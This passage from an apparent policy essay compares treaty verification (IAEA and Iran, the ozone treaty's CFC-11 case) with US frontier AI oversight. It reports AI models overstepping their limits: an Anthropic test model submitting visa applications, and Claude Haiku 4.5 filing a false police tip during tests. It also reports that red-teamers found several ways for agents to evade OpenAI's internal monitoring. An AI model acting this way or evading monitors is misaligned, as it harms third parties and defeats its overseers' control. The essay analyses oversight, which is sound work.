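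The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium. By November 2026, the agency had not seen Iran's stock for about 17 months. It had also lost continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits that shows where material has been. If inspectors returned, they could weigh the material they found but might never be sure they had found it all. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about shortly before the June 2025 attack. They had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing began.

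In June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3 to demand information and access from Iran. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. The Council also has few threats left, since UN sanctions are already back and two countries have bombed the sites that inspectors want to see.

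Iran says that damage from the strikes makes safe access "materially impossible", and that talks on inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens more strikes. It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect what it learns. Britain, France, Germany and the United States accuse Iran of "stonewalling". They say that nothing technical prevents a visit and that inspectors are ready to go (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

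Iran has reason to fear that a new inventory would show its enemies what they missed. But the treaty does not excuse it from inspections on those grounds, and secrecy would also hide any plan to build a bomb. The IAEA has suggested gradual steps, which look more realistic than demanding full access at once. A lasting return of inspectors probably depends on a wider agreement between Iran and the United States, which the agency cannot provide.

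Iran was still a member of the NPT in late November 2026. Its government said that month it had not suspended its commitments, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026). Members of parliament had submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV. On 23 November, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, had said parliament would quickly pass such a law if the leadership decided to leave.

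### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its inspectors stronger formal rights. Any of its 193 members can request a "challenge inspection" of another at 12 hours' notice. The accused country cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop the inspection. By 2024 no member had requested one. Governments may fear that a search would find nothing, or that the accused would demand one in return.

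Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. International inspectors then oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Syria later used chemical weapons again and failed to cooperate with investigators. Inspectors supplied evidence of the violations, and members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. But Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council, so a great power prevented serious punishment, as had happened with North Korea. The matter was still unresolved when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

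The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Members report on their own laboratories each year, and Wasil and colleagues put the convention's permanent support staff at three. The Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret biological weapons programme called Biopreparat from 1973 to 1991. It employed more than 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. The outside world learned of its scale from two defecting scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

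In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for biological weapons inspections, arguing that a cheating state could hide work at sites it did not have to declare and that inspections could expose companies' trade secrets. The first objection has some merit. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample, so no weight of bacteria could serve as a "significant quantity", and vaccine makers use much of the same equipment. But even imperfect inspections would have made a programme as large as Biopreparat harder to hide.

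### How much credit the treaty deserves

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2026 there are nine: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The IAEA then checked the country's records to confirm that the bombs were gone.

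Most members, though, never tried to build a bomb, and many would not have tried even without a treaty. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, and Sweden dropped its own partly because of the cost. Because nearly every country has joined, researchers lack a good comparison group to measure the treaty's effect, as with INPO.

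The members that did pursue secret programmes are a harder test.

| Member | Who exposed the work | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspectors with special powers after a war, 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| North Korea | IAEA sampling, 1992 | A freeze from 1994 to 2002, then a bomb |
| Iran | An exiled opposition group, 2002 | Sanctions, a deal, then air strikes |
| Libya | American and British intelligence, 2003 | Libya gave up its equipment |
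| Syria | Israeli intelligence, 2007 | Israel bombed the reactor |

Only one of the five states has tested a bomb, and its programme was the only one that routine inspections exposed. The other four came to light through war, dissidents or spies. Inspections still helped in ways the table does not show. They stopped governments from openly using their civil plants to make weapons, so a government that cheated had to build hidden ones, which took longer and gave spies more to find. Inspections also gave governments with no secret programme a way to reassure their neighbours. Argentina and Brazil, for example, gave up their rival nuclear programmes and set up a joint inspection agency in 1991.

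The penalty for staying outside the treaty has also mattered, and great powers have sometimes reduced it. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear sales, and from 1992 they generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. In 2008, the United States persuaded the group to make an exception for India. India could then buy foreign uranium and reactors while keeping its bombs, which gave it better terms than the treaty offers to countries that gave up the right to build them.

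## The ozone treaty: making it costly to stay outside

India did well outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but countries that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, could expect to lose trade. Members agreed not to buy certain chemicals from nonmembers, and every country eventually joined.

The treaty controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related compounds, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. These chemicals drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Less ozone means more skin cancer and cataracts. Scientists first suggested the danger in the 1970s, and in 1985 they discovered a startling drop in ozone over Antarctica. Governments negotiated and signed the treaty within two years, as *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* recounts.

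Each country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each had a reason to free-ride. A country that kept producing them could even profit when others cut back, because its factories could take over their customers, an effect economists call leakage.

### What members agreed to

The original text, printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limited members' consumption of five CFCs. Members had to hold consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 consumed 80. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so those exports counted against their own limits. If 20 of the 30 exported tonnes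 had gone to non-members, the country's consumption would have counted as 100 tonnes.

The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven governments representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. A government that ratified early therefore didn't risk having to make cuts while most big consumers carried on as before.

Within a year of that date, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. They also planned to ban imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to consider a ban on goods made using them, which experts later judged impractical. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits. A member that left would face the same bans as any other non-member, whereas North Korea lost little by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

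Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person a year could delay each step by ten years. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by mid-2007, according to economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

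Panels of experts review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Many members of the technology panel work in the industries concerned. This could have let companies exaggerate the difficulty of giving up a chemical. But in a chapter of Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett sees an advantage in it, because governments could phase out a chemical once the panel had identified an alternative. Companies then had a reason to invent alternatives, since they could expect the treaty to create a market for them.

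Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without negotiating a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, though under the original rules that majority also had to account for at least half of members' consumption of the listed chemicals. After six months, the decision binds every member, including those that voted against it. In 1990 members used this procedure to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

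The treaty was weak on checking compliance. Each government reported its own production and trade, and the treaty created no inspectors. Members that miss their targets mostly receive help, and they lose treaty privileges only in extreme cases.

### Barrett's tipping point

Barrett argues that the trade ban made each government's choice depend on how many other countries had joined. A country that joins early loses trade with all the nonmembers, but once most countries have joined, a country that stays out loses trade with the members.

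A small example with invented numbers shows how this can work. It follows a version of Barrett's model that Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021) has used in teaching. Ten identical countries each decide whether to give up CFCs. Doing so costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. If all ten give up CFCs, each has a net gain of 5. But whatever the others do, a country is better off by 4 if it keeps using them.

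Now suppose that trade with each of the other nine countries is worth 2, and that members and non-members cannot trade with each other. If k other countries have joined, joining is worth (k + 1) − 5 + 2k, and staying out is worth k + 2(9 − k).

| Other countries that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 6 | 14 | 12 |
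| 9 | 23 | 9 |

Countries do better inside the treaty than outside it only once membership passes a tipping point between five and six members. Each country's payoff is 23 if all ten join and 18 if none do, but a country that joins alone gets −4. The treaty can solve this problem by taking effect only once seven countries have ratified it. Early ratifiers then risk nothing, and after the seventh ratifies, the other three gain by joining.

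Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) interpret Montreal's entry rule this way in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. They also tested the idea in laboratory games. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to contributions to a shared good. In the other, linking required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups that needed the majority linked trade to contributions less often, but were more likely to succeed when they did, and did better overall.

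Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders might have dismissed the threat as a bluff. Barrett thinks outsiders believed it because members badly wanted to stop production from moving abroad. He reports that members never had to carry out the threat, which is a good sign for the design but makes the ban's effect hard to measure. Wagner (2016) studied the effect indirectly, using the dates on which countries ratified. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the results show that early ratifications led others to ratify because of the trade restrictions. But ratification dates can't fully separate the fear of losing trade from other reasons to follow, such as diplomatic pressure.

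The threat alone might not have persuaded poorer countries to join. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India planned to expand its CFC production and at first resisted joining. It joined in 1992, after members agreed to create the fund. Barrett argues that the payments also made the threat more legitimate, since they left developing countries no worse off for complying.

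### Cheap substitutes and DuPont

The rival explanation is that giving up CFCs was cheap, and that the largest producer, the American company DuPont, had decided to do it anyway. DuPont opposed limits for years but supported international ones from 1986. In March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty, it promised to stop making CFCs altogether. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American producers had reason to prefer a treaty over another domestic law, because a treaty would also bind their foreign rivals.

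*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, points to the reasonable substitutes available for ozone-depleting chemicals and to calculations that most countries would gain more than they spent. For some influential countries, the benefits were large enough to justify acting alone. Such a country is not in a prisoner's dilemma and does not need to be threatened into cutting its use of these chemicals.

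Barrett accepts much of this. He calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable" because the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty closed one market to them and opened another. Stigler would have expected an industry to support such a rule, but this one also protected the public.

Self-interest explains the behaviour of the United States and DuPont better than that of India, which would have gained from selling CFCs while others stopped. DuPont's promise also came after the treaty, so the treaty may have influenced it. A company can invest in a substitute more confidently when the law is about to remove the cheaper original. Most plausibly, substitutes made rich countries willing to start, while the trade ban and the fund brought in the rest. It is still uncertain how much the treaty sped up the world's emissions cuts.

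Substitutes also did not remove every reason to cheat. Some Chinese foam makers were still using a banned CFC in the 2010s, years after alternatives had become available.

### The missing decline in CFC-11

That chemical was CFC-11, once a standard ingredient in insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam was still releasing the gas, but those emissions should have shrunk each year.

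Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the gas had grown. In air measurements from remote sites around the world, the concentration of CFC-11 fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 a year in 2015–2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, the team estimated that emissions had risen from an average of 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of about 13,000, give or take 5,000.

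Montzka and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere could account for at most half of the apparent increase. These changes also could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. Demolition releases CFC-11 from old buildings, but it should have raised emissions first in rich countries, and American emissions had been falling. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii also began to rise and fall each autumn together with industrial pollutants from eastern Asia. From this evidence, the team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

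Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan were close enough to narrow the search. CFC-11 levels there spiked when polluted air passed overhead, and the spikes grew after 2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) combined these readings with models of how air moves. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, as Nature Asia summarised. That was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase.

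Journalists and environmental campaigners had meanwhile looked for the companies using CFC-11. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, evidence emerged in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies were using it to make foam. China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties. Chinese officials told treaty meetings that inspectors had found banned chemicals in factories, but in far smaller amounts than the air measurements implied. They also reported arrests, seizures and the demolition of production facilities (idw covers both reports).

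Global emissions then fell quickly, dropping by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019 to 52,000 tonnes, near their level before 2013, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Park, Prinn, Rigby and colleagues (2021) reported in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* that the region's emissions had also returned to their earlier level, at about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. They judged that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay to the ozone layer's recovery. But the illegal production may have left up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in foam and other products, and much of that could still leak out.

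The treaty's reporting system did not reveal the production, because no government had declared it. Scientists could prove the violation without entering China, whereas nuclear inspectors had to take their samples inside North Korea. The violators in China were also companies rather than the government. These foam makers were breaking Chinese law, and the authorities had already closed some illegal plants before 2019, so China's government could punish them without giving up a programme of its own. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how the treaty would cope with a government determined to cheat.

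Detection was also slow and partly lucky. Emissions began rising around 2013, but the world learned of the rise only in 2018 and of its main source in 2019. The two stations that traced that source happened to be downwind of the provinces the emissions came from. The monitoring network could not locate the rest of the increase, and The Conversation (2019) noted that the study had exposed shortcomings in the network's detection of regional emissions.

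### Ozone recovery and the treaty in 2026

According to the most recent full scientific assessment, from 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if countries keep to their present policies. The assessment also found that factories using CFCs and similar compounds as raw materials, a use the treaty allows, were releasing more than expected. The next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

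Members have since extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many companies adopted in place of CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to reduce them gradually. Almost all the countries it covers have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

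When members met in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed to give the fund $695 million for 2027–2029. Only $360 million is new money, and the rest is carried over from earlier years. They made less progress on checking compliance. Air measurements of HFC-23, an especially strong greenhouse gas, still do not match what countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members encouraged one another to share emissions data voluntarily and asked their scientific panel for more analysis. They could not agree on measures to improve data reporting and combat illegal trade.

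After the CFC-11 case, the atmospheric scientist Ray Weiss said that treaty members were taking steps to expand air monitoring in key regions (University of Bristol (2021)). Five years later, they were still discussing new stations, particularly for the global South. The November meeting ended without a decision because members disagreed on issues including the arrangements for potential host countries. An illegal factory far from any station could still raise global emissions for years before anyone traced the source.

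## Frontier AI in the United States

Seven AI companies made joint safety promises to the White House in July 2023, but nobody arranged to check whether they kept them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, members report their production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists can compare those reports with measurements of the air.

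American oversight has grown since then, mostly through more promises. As of December 2026, the federal government relies on voluntary agreements and informal pressure. Three states have passed binding laws, but only California's is in force. The labs decide what outside evaluators can see, and members of Congress have proposed three bills that would change this.

### What the 2023 pledges achieved

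In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13% and the average was 54%.

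A low score means that a company published no evidence of keeping its commitments, not necessarily that it broke them. Only one of the eight commitments required public reports. Apple had signed five months before the cut-off, and some signatories hardly build models.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Some may have kept quiet about their defences for security reasons, though Wang and colleagues think companies could reveal more without helping thieves.

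High scores are also hard to interpret. The six best performers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' own association, and might have tested their models and published reports even without a pledge. The pledges outlasted the Biden administration, whose main AI order President Trump revoked, but a pledge can easily stay in place when companies don't have to prove they are keeping it. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state exactly what a company must do and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months.

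Labs have also made their own promises. Anthropic had pledged to hold back its models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement calling it unsafe, The Next Web reported. Gan's model suggests that pausing alone achieves much less than a shared rule, so Anthropic had a reason to change its policy. But the change also shows that outsiders can't rely much on a promise that only the company enforces.

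### Testing agreements, export controls and phone calls

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, checks AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from the Biden years, and it added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The companies give it early access to new models, but officials do not block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

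The administration had briefly considered a stricter approach. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of a process in which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that the order Trump signed in June set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access.

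That same month, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power when it issued an export-control directive barring non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A company that serves the public online can't easily sort its users by citizenship, and Fable 5 went offline. The government later lifted the controls.

The directive showed that the government could disrupt a model's release without a new law. But export controls govern who may use a technology and set no standard for how safe a model must be, so other labs could learn little from the episode about how to avoid the same treatment.

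Officials also apply pressure informally. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls this "government by phone call". The White House indicates what it wants, and labs comply because they are wary of what might happen if they refuse. Leicht doubts that OpenAI or Anthropic would risk their planned stock market listings by suing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a bill to license AI models as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. OpenAI therefore has good reason to seek approval for a powerful model, although no federal law requires it to.

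This kind of pressure works quickly, but officials can also use it against safeguards. Anthropic resisted Pentagon demands to loosen its limits on military use of its models. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and several lawsuits followed. Other labs could conclude that strict safeguards are bad for business.

CAISI is in a weak position. Leicht praises its staff but says the center is caught up in Commerce Department politics and unlikely to have the administration's full trust. Several other parts of the government want to control AI policy, and any expertise CAISI builds could go unused if one of them takes over.

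### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
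- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

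Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Membership of the various voluntary schemes overlaps only partly.

| Company | Signed the 2023 pledges | CAISI agreement by June 2026 | Signed the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
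| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |

A company can therefore choose which kinds of checks to accept. Staying out of the accord brings it no obvious disadvantage, unlike a utility that leaves INPO or a country that stays outside the ozone treaty.

The administration created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules.

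The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. One of the leaders, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system for labs to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and similar problems.

Aviation's experience with NASA suggests that such reports should go to a body that cannot punish the people who file them. The Pentagon buys AI models and has been in court with Anthropic, so a lab might hesitate to send a Pentagon official an honest account of a failure.

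In early December the White House published dates for the accord's promises. By 31 December 2026 each signatory is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies choose their own auditors and write the internal standards, so one lab's "minimum" could be far below another's. The auditors report to the company's board. A lab could meet every deadline, learn in March that its controls don't work, and carry on without penalty under the accord.

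The dates are still an improvement on 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor, and a company that has not will have to explain why. But auditors may be hard to find, because few organisations can do this work and six companies will be looking for one in the same month.

### Three state laws

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

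| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

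Each law requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers covered by the law must also publish a report before releasing a new model.

Some information goes only to officials. In California, developers send the Office of Emergency Services incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Members of the public can report incidents too. The state may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but these reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In Illinois, incident reports go to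 the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and the agency also receives quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

California's law is based on the reasoning that officials know too little to write detailed rules, but could act too late if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Ziosi and others, explains how the law tries to address both problems. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check what the companies claim. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.

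The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen the checking, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Few people know this field well, and they move between government and AI companies. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an outside adviser has joined OpenAI.

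The conservative American Enterprise Institute reached a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws and concludes that mandatory transparency is the right way to begin because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

These laws turn voluntary practice into a legal duty but leave most of the content to the labs, which write the frameworks they must follow. Responsible Care had a similar weakness. State law is stricter in that an attorney general can sue a lab that ignores its framework.

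The fines are small. The heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that. By Becker's formula, even if detection were certain, the fine would deter a first violation only if it was worth less than $1 million to the company. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter a lab more than the fine does.

Important models could also fall below the computing threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer if any of its models exceeded the threshold, but it might not have to publish a report before releasing those below it.

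### How Illinois added audits

Outside audits have been the most disputed part of these laws. California's legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed them. New York's legislators dropped them after fierce opposition. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill that required audits and also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while those close to what the industry already did became law.

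That pattern could reflect capture or sensible compromise. Illinois is some evidence against capture, because it passed an audit requirement less than a year after two larger states gave up on one. The revenue threshold also spares small companies the heaviest duties, whereas Stigler would have expected the leading firms to want rules that burden their smaller rivals.

The Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the emergency agency also get a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may see less than the auditor did.

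The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The auditor also checks only whether the company has substantially complied with the law, so a lab that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

### Can the state laws last?

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that pass burdensome ones.

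Opponents of state laws say a company should not have to follow dozens of different rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute essay, calls such a patchwork costly and confusing and argues for one federal law to replace it. The objection is reasonable in general but weaker for frontier AI, because the three state laws share most of their definitions and duties. New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely (IAPP, *The New Frontier*). A lab that operates in all three states can meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere.

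OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis for a national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Each state has also prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow substantially equivalent federal standards to meet some state duties, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Congress could therefore set national rules without first abolishing the state ones.

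### What evaluators get to see

In 2026 two researchers from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents that work inside the company, and OpenAI gave them deep access. METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that they had found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When the testing began, OpenAI was also not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

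Skilled outsiders thus found serious gaps in a few weeks, and OpenAI closed at least one of them without a regulator forcing it to. But no law required OpenAI to give them access. A lab with worse monitoring would have more reason to refuse, so the labs that invite evaluators may not be typical. The terms of access also vary. Leicht complains that evaluators a developer invited to investigate an incident got six days and then had to explain everything they had not been allowed to do.

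In the second case, the company itself was slow to find the problem. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October, along with other unintended actions its models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

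State law would probably not have revealed this sooner. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a company doesn't have to report one it hasn't noticed. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. In Illinois it covers deaths and injuries after a loss of control or a theft of weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A false tip that harmed nobody does not obviously fit. Aviation learned a great deal from near misses, but a law that requires reports mainly after serious harm will produce few reports of near misses.

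Leicht wants the government to back outside evaluators who would work inside labs permanently, reading internal messages and logs and investigating incidents. They would have little power themselves but could call an official who had more. Leicht argues that private evaluators have more expertise than the government and better relations with lab staff, and that putting officials inside private companies would be too intrusive.

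Evaluators who get on well with a lab may also become reluctant to criticise it. Leicht accepts this but thinks the danger is greater now, while labs can decide which evaluators to let in. That seems right. But Leicht also concedes that the government would have to supervise the evaluators, and so would still need some expertise. Few groups are ready for the role. Leicht considers METR the closest, with Apollo Research some way behind.

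### Three bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer and two colleagues |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
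| Who can block a model | The government | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| When | If it judges a model dangerous | Before release | Before internal or external use |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The government would have to show that a particular model was dangerous, without an agreed standard for judging it. The MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. If the evidence was unclear, the model would stay off the market, which is how foreign regulators treated the Boeing 737 MAX.

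Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government staff do the testing. It would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. This matters because a lab may use its best model long before the public hears of it. About a week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company revealed that it was already using a stronger model internally.

The draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Neither the White House accord nor the state laws contain such a limit.

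The bill's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028.

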